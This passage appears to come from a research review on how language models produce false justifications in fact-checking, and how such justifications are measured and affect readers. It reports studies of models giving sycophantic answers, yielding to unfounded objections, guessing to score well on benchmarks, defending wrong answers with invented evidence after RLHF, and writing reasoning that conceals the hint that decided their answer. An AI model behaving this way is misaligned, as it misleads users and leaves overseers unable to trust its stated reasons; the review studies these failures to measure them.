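Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements that the sorting gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability it gives to the accepted statements and their true share.

The proof covers two kinds of sorting error. In the first, the sorting accepts false statements. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write them. In the second, the sorting rejects many valid statements. A well-calibrated model must still give the rejected group about as much total probability as it really has. Only a little of this can fall on valid statements, because they are few relative to false ones and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on false statements.

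For any person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. A model that has never seen the birthday and spreads its probability evenly gives every date 1/365, just below the threshold. The sorting therefore rejects every date, including the correct one, and gets half of the test wrong. If answering "I don't know" is not an option, the formula implies that at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the dates the model writes will be false. The actual share is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

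Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pre-training. The share of facts seen only once is an estimate of how many facts the model hasn't seen at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

A fact-checker also has to answer the question "Is this statement valid?" A model that can't tell true statements of some kind from false ones is liable both to give wrong verdicts on them and to offer false ones as its reasons. This would explain why false justifications turn up where verdicts are least reliable, and why their wording doesn't show that they are false.

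The theorem holds for any language model, but it guarantees many errors only if the model is well calibrated, as models tend to be after pre-training. OpenAI's measurements show that GPT-4 was well calibrated at that stage and less so after reinforcement learning. An assistant could avoid these errors by declining to answer, and the theorem doesn't explain why assistants often answer anyway.

### Rewards for guessing

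Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers test language models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025 gave no credit for "I don't know".

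Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower. They also had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but lost accuracy, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would reject this improvement.

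The arithmetic is sound, but we can only infer how much it has shaped real models from how developers choose and advertise them. The argument also applies only partly to fact-checking. In tests with three labels, "not enough information" earns full credit when it is right, and several models give that verdict too often, which a general habit of bold guessing can't explain.

The argument applies better to justifications, because accuracy and macro-F1 measure only the verdict. A model can invent a law or a date in its reasons without lowering its score, as long as the label is right.

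### What raters reward

Many developers also train models on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters can't easily check an answer, or share the user's mistaken belief, they may prefer the answer that sounds right.

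Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. In the idealised form of the method, the new probability of an answer y to a prompt x is proportional to

p_old(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y))

where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correction (the numbers are again invented). With β = 1, the share of agreeing answers rises to 54%, and with β = 2 to 76%. If the model agreed only 1% of the time to begin with, β = 1 raises the share to just 2.7%. Training of this kind therefore does the most damage where the model was already unsure.

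Shapira and colleagues then tested whether publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they sampled several answers to one of these prompts and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common as they sampled more answers, while on the other prompts it became less common.

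The reward models encourage agreement on some questions but correction on most. The result is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in commercial assistants, whose developers use their own reward models.

Some sycophancy does not come from raters. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the raw text predictor to the finished assistant. Every raw model already shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt endorsed, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. A model would learn this from text written by people, since experts are right more often than strangers.

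The tendency to give way when a user objects has a different origin, which appears to be post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the raw models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained version dropped its answer more often than the raw model it came from. If the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. This looks like compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would give up its firmer answers less often.

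For fact-checking, these results suggest that "Check this claim" is a safer prompt than "I'm fairly sure this is true, isn't it?" They also suggest that a verdict is worth little if it changes when the user objects without giving a reason. But the tests used multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, and they measured answers, not justifications.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to choose between two answers to questions about long stories and argue for its choice. After RLHF, the model's answers were no more accurate, but the people who judged them accepted 65.1% of the wrong ones, up from 41.0%. With a different reward model, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Wen and colleagues report that the trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence and subtly faulty reasoning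 about cause and effect.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for this experiment and found serious flaws, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, and in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, only the question, the two options and the argument, so it couldn't reward truth, only arguments that sounded good.

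Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reward models. They used the newer Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human judges, so nobody knows how persuasive the better-trained model's remaining errors would have been.

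The original figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. They are more informative about training where neither the writer nor the grader can see the source. Something similar may happen when raters compare two fact-checks without opening the cited documents, although neither study tested that.

### Reasons first or verdict first

If a model writes its reasons before the verdict, the probability of a complete answer is

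p(reasons, verdict | claim) = p(reasons | claim) × p(verdict | claim, reasons)

A model's verdict depends on the reasons it has just written, including any it made up. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to reason before judging a story that China's 18th National Congress had approved marriage from the age of 18. GPT-3.5 first stated, falsely, that the law already allowed this, and then concluded that the story was real.

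Suppose the model has a 60% chance of writing the false rule and a 40% chance of writing the correct one, and that it calls the story real 95% of the time after the false rule and 10% of the time after the correct one. The chance of a wrong verdict is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 61%. The false rule accounts for 57 of those 61 percentage points, so the model can be quite reliable in going from rule to verdict and still pass the error on.

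GPT-3.5's reasoning also had a gap. The false rule made the story sound plausible, but it counts against the story, because the Congress would have had nothing to approve if the law already allowed marriage at 18.

GPT-3.5 may have recalled the law wrongly, or the claim may have suggested the rule, since the reasons depend on the claim and models' outputs shift towards statements in their prompts. One printed example isn't enough to tell which happened, or whether GPT-3.5 would have called the story real without giving reasons.

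The reasons a model writes also depend on the prompt. Another of Hu and colleagues' items promised detailed photos of the tendon surgery of Liu Xiang, a Chinese hurdler. When they asked only whether it was true, GPT-3.5 wrongly called it real. When told to consider common sense, it wrote that photos of real operations don't usually become public. When told to consider the wording, it wrote that the item was emotional and tried to attract attention. The model could produce good reasons for doubt, but it didn't use them when the prompt didn't specify an approach.

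If the verdict comes first, the order of the formula changes:

p(verdict, reasons | claim) = p(verdict | claim) × p(reasons | claim, verdict)

When a model gives its verdict first, the reasons that follow depend on that verdict. In the text that models learn from, an article that opens by calling a claim false usually goes on to argue that it is false, so the most probable continuation is a case for the verdict, whatever the verdict is. The standard *HALLMARK* prompt asked for the label first, then the confidence and the type of fabrication, and then a brief reason. A model that had flagged a real paper as fabricated then had to name the type of fabrication and explain it.

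When a model gives its reasons before its verdict, the reasoning can improve the verdict or make it worse. This fits Hu and colleagues' tests, where reasoning had a mixed effect on GPT-3.5's scores.

Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, blur the distinction. Their reply may open with the verdict, but the verdict follows reasoning that the user may never see. The justification in the reply is a separate text, written after both the reasoning and the verdict, and it may leave out what mattered in the reasoning.

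### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are what led to its answer by adding a cue to the prompt that favors one answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some prompts, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). In others, the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. Although the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion, and instead justified the answer the cue favored as though they had reached it from the question alone.

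Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Their hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so length is not a sign that an explanation is faithful.

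The problem seems to be rarer without planted hints, which are unusual. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and argued for each answer. At least one of the two arguments must be wrong, and a consistent lean towards one answer suggests that something other than the stated facts decided it. They found this pattern in 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. These questions are closer to ordinary fact-checking than the planted hints are, and the low figure for Claude is encouraging.

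Chandna and colleagues found an extreme case by accident. When they repeated the original training with the shortened stories, the model chose the same letter in about 98% of its answers. It still wrote an argument for each answer, but those arguments can hardly have determined which letter it chose.

None of these experiments shows that an unfaithful justification is false. A model that answers "refuted" only because the user doubted the marriage story may still cite the correct minimum ages. If the user had said the story sounded right, the same model might have answered "supported" and cited a law that doesn't exist.

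## How can a false justification be measured?

Accuracy and macro-F1 measure only the verdict, and a correct verdict can rest on bad reasons. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave three models 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresents a real study it cites, along with the full study. The models had to give a verdict and explain it. When a model correctly judged a claim "incorrect", the researchers split one of its explanations into separate arguments, one for each fallacy the model had named, such as a hasty generalisation. An argument passed if it matched the one expert reviewers had given, or if it was grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict.

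| Model | Right verdicts | Arguments matching the experts' | Arguments that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 19.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.4% | 10.2% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.6% | 11.9% | 86.9% |

Between 13% and 20% of the arguments for correct verdicts failed. Claude's arguments were slightly better than the other models', even though its verdicts were by far the worst. However, the last two columns cover only the claims each model got right, and the claims Claude got right may have been easier.

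*CANDY* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese misinformation, links flawed explanations mainly to wrong verdicts (91.2%, against 8.8% for right ones). These figures are probably shares of all flawed explanations, since they add up to 100%. A strong link is close to inevitable, because valid inferences from true statements can't lead to a false conclusion. A measure of justifications is therefore most useful if it finds flaws behind right verdicts or shows where the argument for a wrong verdict fails.

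### Counting the supported statements

The most common measure is factual precision, which FActScore made popular in 2023. A language model splits a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information. A program then looks up passages on each one, usually in Wikipedia, and a language model decides whether they support it. The score is

P = S / T

where T is the number of statements and S the number that the source supports.

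FActScore was built for biographies. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several successors. SAFE searches the web for each statement. VeriScore does too, but first picks out the statements that can be verified. VeriFastScore, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, is much faster because it extracts and checks all the statements in roughly one pass. *EAVer* (2026) presents a system that checks related statements together and stores the evidence for reuse.

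A text can get perfect precision by making one safe statement. Some measures therefore add a recall term, min(1, S/K), where K is a typical number of statements, and combine it with precision into an F1 score. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared a Llama model with five versions trained to be more factual. One version had learned to answer requests for biographies so briefly that it made only 0.6 checkable statements on average. It had the highest precision of the six models and the lowest F1 score.

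The bigger problem is that precision measures the statements in a justification but not its inferences. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT argue both for and against a set of claims for an experiment with readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. When asked to explain why this was false, ChatGPT mentioned proposals for future missions and concluded that "more than one spacecraft has visited Neptune". It then wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the claim of more than 13.

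| Statement in the justification | Kind | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager 2 visited Neptune on 25 August 1989 | Fact | Yes |
| There have been proposals for an orbital mission | Fact | Yes |
| There have been proposals for a flyby mission | Fact | Yes |
| Neptune has 14 known moons | Fact | Yes, in 2023 |
| So more than one spacecraft has visited Neptune | Inference | No |
| Having 14 moons contradicts having more than 13 | Inference | No |

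The justification scores 4/4, or 100%, if only the facts count, and 4/6, or 67%, if the inferences count too. A real tool might give a score in between. It would probably extract the first inference, which looks like an ordinary statement about Neptune, and find no support for it. The second inference is about what the claim means, so a tool that looks for verifiable facts could easily skip it, which would give 4/5, or 80%.

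The score also depends on how finely the tool splits the text. Treating the two proposals as one statement lowers the score from 67% to 60%, although the text is the same. Schmidt and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, define an atomic fact as minimal and independent, but their list of questions still includes what counts as one.

Even 60% is too high, because the verdict depends entirely on the two inferences, and both are wrong. An average gives the date of the flyby as much weight as either inference. Reporting two scores would be more informative, here four out of four for the facts and zero out of two for the inferences.

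Software can check some inferences, such as that 14 is more than 13, without a language model judging their validity. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes VeriFin, which checks financial claims against companies' filings and uses a logic solver for the arithmetic. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems compared with it accepted between 6 and 92. However, few justifications consist of arithmetic, and the survey found no criterion in the literature that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split into atomic claims.

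Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, measured how badly splitting a text into separate facts can fail. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them as if the same events had happened in a different order. In one example, a man is violent, and his partner leaves him and later goes out with someone else. In the altered version, her outing seems to provoke the violence. FActScore rated a random accurate summary above a random altered one 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.2% when it compared the whole summary with the source. FActScore used the same model, so the splitting lost the information about order. Current models would probably do better than 64.2% on whole texts, but even a better model can't recover the order of events after the splitting has removed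 it.

Confusing people who share a name causes a similar failure. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that combines the lives of two men called Dick Hanley, one from American football and the other a swimmer. The paragraph has a FActScore of 100%, because Wikipedia supports each statement for one man or the other.

The scores also depend on details of the procedure. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same texts, it extracted the same list of claims less than half the time. When they checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length, because a true statement that the source doesn't mention counts the same as a false one. Leaving out statements irrelevant to the request lowered precision by another 4 to 7 points on biographies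 and 11 to 15 on other requests. Padding a justification with true but irrelevant facts would therefore inflate its score.

These tools do worst on difficult material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested them on 621 claims from AI-written research reports. SAFE judged 55.9% of the claims correctly and VeriScore 52.5%, both below the roughly 59% that calling every claim supported would have scored. VeriScore recognised only 37% of the supported claims, because the evidence is often spread over a long document and search results show only snippets. With the same underlying model, GPT-4.1, a checker that reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them judged 83.4% correctly, at a cost of $1.16 per claim.

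### Taking the evidence away

A justification can consist of true statements and valid inferences and still be unfaithful, if the model would have given the same verdict without the evidence it cites. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, test for this by removing that evidence:

1. The model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It gives a verdict and the numbers of the sentences it relied on.
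2. A program deletes those sentences and asks for a new verdict on what remains.
3. The program repeats this until it has deleted evidence four times.

The full list of sentences supports or refutes every test claim, so the verdict should change to "not enough information" once the relevant sentences are removed. One example claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. Without the sentence that says so, a Llama 3 model still answers "supported" and cites a different sentence that doesn't establish the claim.

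Let a₀ be the share of claims that the model labels correctly at first, and aᵣ the share that it still gives the original correct label after r deletions. Deng and colleagues define three metrics:

- Immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀
- End-state retention = 1 − a₄/a₀
- Ideal offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4

The first covers the reaction to the first deletion, the second the position at the end, and the third the average over all four rounds. Higher is better for all three, despite the names of the last two. For example, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 83.1% of FEVER claims correctly at first. Its immediate sensitivity of 43.8% means that it still gave the same label to about 47% of all the claims after losing the sentences it had cited. After four deletions it still did so for about 27%. The full results on FEVER, in per cent, were:

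| Model | Accuracy | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.2 | 67.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard fine-tuning | 96.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REAL training | 95.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

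The most accurate model in the table, Llama after standard fine-tuning, depended least on its evidence. It kept its verdict on about 86% of all claims even after four deletions. Deng and colleagues attribute this to knowledge stored in the model. But they had left out claims labelled "not enough information", so the standard fine-tuning data apparently contained no examples with that answer, and a model trained to choose between two labels will keep choosing between them. A classifier trained on all three FEVER labels might do much better, but the study didn't test one.

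REAL, short for Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning, supplies the missing cases. Each training claim appears twice, once with all the sentences and once without the relevant ones. The model learns to give the right label and cite the evidence in the first case, and to answer "not enough information" and cite nothing in the second. The loss is

L = −log p(correct label, evidence | claim, all sentences) − log p("not enough information", no evidence | claim, remaining sentences)

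FEVER's annotators didn't mark every sentence that settles a claim, so deleting only the marked ones could leave good evidence in the text and teach the model to ignore it. Deng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5 32B look for more, and added the sentences that most of them chose. Without this step, immediate sensitivity on FEVER stayed at 98.8%, but the model became much worse at finding the evidence in scientific abstracts. Sensitivity fell to 10.8% when they kept the step but dropped the paired examples.

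The trained behaviour carried over to datasets the model hadn't trained on. Immediate sensitivity was 92.2% on SciFact, 95.6% on Climate-FEVER and 92.6% on Check-COVID, a collection of claims about the pandemic. REAL also raised a smaller Qwen model's sensitivity on FEVER from 60.0% to 99.0%. Deng and colleagues' claim that REAL doesn't sacrifice accuracy is true in comparison with the untrained Llama, but on Climate-FEVER REAL reached only 74.9%, compared with 84.5% for standard fine-tuning. Climate-FEVER's evidence consists of isolated sentences, so a model that fills the gaps from memory may have an advantage there.

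Scores near 100% are less impressive than they look, because REAL trains a model to do almost exactly the task being tested. To look for a deeper change, the researchers compared the model's internal state after each deletion with its state when it judges a claim from memory. As evidence was deleted, the untrained Llama moved towards the memory state on three of the four datasets, and the REAL version moved less. On SciFact the untrained model's shift was tiny, from 0.427 to 0.456 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, and on Climate-FEVER the two models' results overlapped.

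Low immediate sensitivity doesn't prove that a model relies on memory either. If another sentence on the list also settles the claim, the model is right to keep its verdict. The model may also have cited the wrong sentence, leaving the real evidence in place. Later deletions should gradually remove this remaining evidence, so end-state retention is the better guide. On SciFact, GPT-4o-mini's immediate sensitivity was only 62.8%, but by the fourth deletion it had abandoned 99.1% of its correct verdicts.

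None of the three metrics measures how the model reasons from the evidence it depends on. A model would score perfectly on all three if it really did infer from passages about proposed missions that several spacecraft had visited Neptune, and dropped that false verdict when the passages were removed.

### Sorting the errors by type

In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and look for the specific error in a text. They trained a model, InFi-Checker, to go through a text sentence by sentence, find the evidence in a source document, name the type of error, explain it and write a correction. They started with accurate multi-sentence claims about news and Wikipedia articles, and had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet insert six types of error using nine methods. This produced 15,660 training examples and, from other documents, 519 test examples. The table shows the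 percentage of each error type that three models named correctly. GPT-4o received one worked example and GPT-5 received none.

| Error type | How it can arise | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | InFi-Checker (Qwen3 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | A forecast becomes a fact | 84.7 | 63.5 | 93.5 |
| Entity | One name replaces another | 61.9 | 57.1 | 91.7 |
| Circumstance | The time or place changes | 44.8 | 62.1 | 87.5 |
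| Co-reference | One person gets credit for another's actions | 75.0 | 42.2 | 100.0 |
| Discourse link | Cause and effect swap places | 0.0 | 16.7 | 88.9 |
| Extrinsic | A detail isn't in the document | 94.7 | 60.5 | 96.8 |
| No error | | 91.7 | 41.3 | 88.0 |
| Average | | 64.7 | 49.1 | 92.3 |

These six types only partly fit the Neptune justification. Presenting proposed missions as actual visits is a predicate error, like changing "the company forecast growth" to "the company grew". The mistake about 14 moons doesn't fit any of the types well. The closest is the discourse link, which GPT-4o missed in all 30 test cases.

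The large gap between InFi-Checker and the prompted models is partly due to the test. A model gets no credit for noticing an error if it gives the wrong type, and only InFi-Checker was trained on thousands of examples showing how the types differ. The same methods also produced its training and test errors. When Bai and colleagues had a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, insert the errors, InFi-Checker's average fell to 81.5%, still far above the 45.3% of the best prompted model. GPT-4.1 filtered the test set. Bai and colleagues describe the set as manually verified, but people checked only a sample of 140 items and found two mistakes.

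Errors that nobody planted are much harder to identify. On FRANK, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human-labelled errors, InFi-Checker averaged only 38.7% over the same types, and the best prompted model in that comparison scored 32.7%. When the task was only to detect whether a summary contained an error, InFi-Checker scored 77.2%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.2 (77.1%) and GPT-5 (76.5%).

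On that simpler question, InFi-Checker's average macro-F1 across six benchmarks was 83.7, ahead of the other specialised verifiers MiniCheck (81.4), AlignScore (80.5), FactCG (80.3) and ClearCheck (79.4), but behind GPT-5 (85.9). A second version, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 77.5, so the base model matters more than the differences between most of these systems. InFi-Checker is useful for measuring justifications mainly because it identifies a sentence and a kind of mistake, which a person can then check.

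### Asking more than once

Unlike the methods so far, SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, needs no source beyond the model itself. It puts the same question to the model several times and checks each sentence of the first answer against the other answers. If the model has learned a fact, the answers should agree, whereas invented details tend to vary. Asking GPT-4o repeatedly for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation might show that its answer is invented.

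Semantic entropy turns the same idea into a single number. A program groups the sampled answers by meaning, treating two answers as the same if each entails the other, and calculates

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a model answers ten times whether Chinese law lets people marry at 18, and says yes six times and no four times. Then H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. The high value is a useful warning. But if the model has learned the false rule firmly and says yes all ten times, H is 0, the same as for a fact it knows perfectly.

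Repeated errors of this kind do occur. In the test by Ghafoor and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict in all three runs on every claim, yet fewer than half of its verdicts were right. For 39% of the claims, it endorsed the false statement. The researchers had set the randomness very low, which makes agreement more likely, and they compared verdicts, not reasons. Even so, anyone who took agreement as a sign of truth would have trusted every wrong verdict. Disagreement between samples is a good reason to check a justification, but a justification should not go unchecked just because the samples agree.

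### Model judges and human raters

Nearly all these measures rely on a language model at some point, to split a text, compare it with a source or grade an argument. Researchers usually test such a judge by comparing its labels with people's. Amatya and colleagues had two of their own researchers label the same 300 statements without seeing VeriScore's labels. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%, while the two agreed with each other on only 78%. Where both people agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the statements it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Statements that VeriScore marks as unsupported are therefore often supported, so a low score is a reason to check a justification more closely, not proof that it is false.

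Agreement is much lower on specialised material. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) had two people with a degree in the relevant field check statements from each of five areas of scholarship, 958 statements in all. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.30 between the two people, 0.27 between VeriScore and people, and 0.05 between OpenFActScore, an open version of FActScore, and people. The raters relied mainly on search results that VeriScore had found, which helped raise its agreement with them. Kappa between the two people was 0.57 in the life sciences but only 0.06 in the arts and humanities, where their ratings could hardly serve as a standard for judging a tool.

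Experts can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in reports on their own subjects. The researchers knew the correct answers for 143 of the claims, including 120 in which they had planted errors. The specialists judged 60.8% of these 143 claims correctly, less than the 84% they would have scored by rejecting every one. They could then revise their answers after reviewing the verdicts and reasons of three increasingly capable AI checkers, which raised their accuracy to 90.9%.

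In the first round of this review, specialists switched to the right answer 80% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI right. They deferred to the AI 17% of the time when they had been right and it had been wrong. When both had been wrong, no specialist found the right answer.

Shared mistakes are also the main danger when one language model grades another. A grader that has learned the same false rule about marriage in China as the writer will accept a justification based on it. A reliable source helps the grader check facts, but the grader must still detect bad inferences without help, and confident prose may sway its verdict, as it may sway a human reader's. In Seo and colleagues' search for wrong labels, about 20% of the reasons that GPT-4o-mini had approved were mistaken.

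The choice of grader can change the result. Amatya and colleagues had GPT-4o grade short answers to questions about common misconceptions, then repeated the grading with gpt-oss-120b. Up to a third of the grades changed.

Ghafoor and colleagues' comparison of arguments is also partly circular. GPT-5 extracted the arguments from every model's explanations, including its own, and all three tested models helped to grade them. One of the researchers reread the arguments that had failed a first check against the study. This raised the share of Qwen3's arguments that counted as grounded, though different from the experts', from 49.6% to 81.1%. The pass rates of 80% to 87% therefore depend heavily on the judgement of one person, who knew which model had written each argument.

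*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure that doesn't require anyone to grade the reasons. Readers see a model's answer to a question, along with its justification, and judge whether the answer is correct. The researchers already know the correct answer, so they can check these judgments. A justification scores well if it helps readers accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In a simplified example with invented numbers, readers accept 90% of a model's right answers but reject only 20% of its wrong ones. Their average accuracy is (90% + 20%)/2, or 55%, compared with 50% for guessing, even if they liked the explanations. The actual measure also accounts for what readers would have decided without the justification.

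The paper found that more accurate models don't necessarily score higher on this measure. But a good score doesn't mean the justification is true or faithful, since Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of meaningless highlights would score very well.

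## What do false justifications do to people's beliefs?

People who read a language model's argument for a wrong verdict often accept the verdict, and can judge claims less accurately than people who had no help. Much of this effect comes from the verdict, and the reasons given for it add to the effect. Whether the model's help makes readers more accurate overall depends mainly on how often the model is wrong.

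### Explanations of claims written to deceive

The false explanation about Neptune's moons comes from an experiment in which Si and colleagues asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims were hard because they came from FM2, a game whose players try to fool each other. One group saw only the claims. Other groups also saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, or ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on those paragraphs, or both. Another group saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

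ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims. The table gives the share of claims that readers judged correctly:

| What readers saw | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

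(The two approximate figures follow from the columns to their right.)

Overall, ChatGPT's explanations helped readers as much as the passages did, and readers took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, readers were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. These claims were hard for everyone, but people with no help still got 49% of them right.

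Readers accepted 87% of ChatGPT's right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, so they showed some judgement. Even so, they scored 74%, less than the 78% they would have scored by copying every verdict. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that an explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

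People who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because they noticed that it contradicted itself (41% of such cases). For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx. A better model would contradict itself less often, so its remaining errors might be harder to notice.

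Showing readers arguments for both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT had got wrong. It lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73% on the claims ChatGPT had got right, because the model could generate convincing arguments for falsehoods. One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins, when he was fifth. The argument for it contained only the assertion that he was third, and some readers believed it.

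Adding the passages to the explanation raised accuracy on the claims with wrong explanations only from 35% to 43%, which could be chance, and readers took slightly longer than with the passages alone. Si and colleagues write in their introduction that both methods significantly reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong output), but their own test supports this only for the two-sided arguments.

Each group had just 16 people, who each saw four or five wrong explanations on average, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The explanations also came from GPT-3.5 in mid-2023. Because every ordinary explanation contained a verdict, the experiment can't show whether the reasons or the verdict misled people.

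### Headlines that ChatGPT couldn't confirm

A much larger experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), found no overall benefit from ChatGPT. The researchers showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. The researchers measured discernment, the proportion of true headlines a person believes minus the proportion of false ones they believe.

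Among the people asked about belief, those who saw ChatGPT's answers had 4.5 points less discernment than those who saw only the headlines. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 10.0 points to a gain of 0.9, so there may have been no effect. Fact-checks written by a person raised discernment by 18.1 points. Among the people asked about sharing, human fact-checks raised discernment by 9.0 points and ChatGPT's answers made almost no difference.

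ChatGPT's verdicts explain much of this gap:

| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

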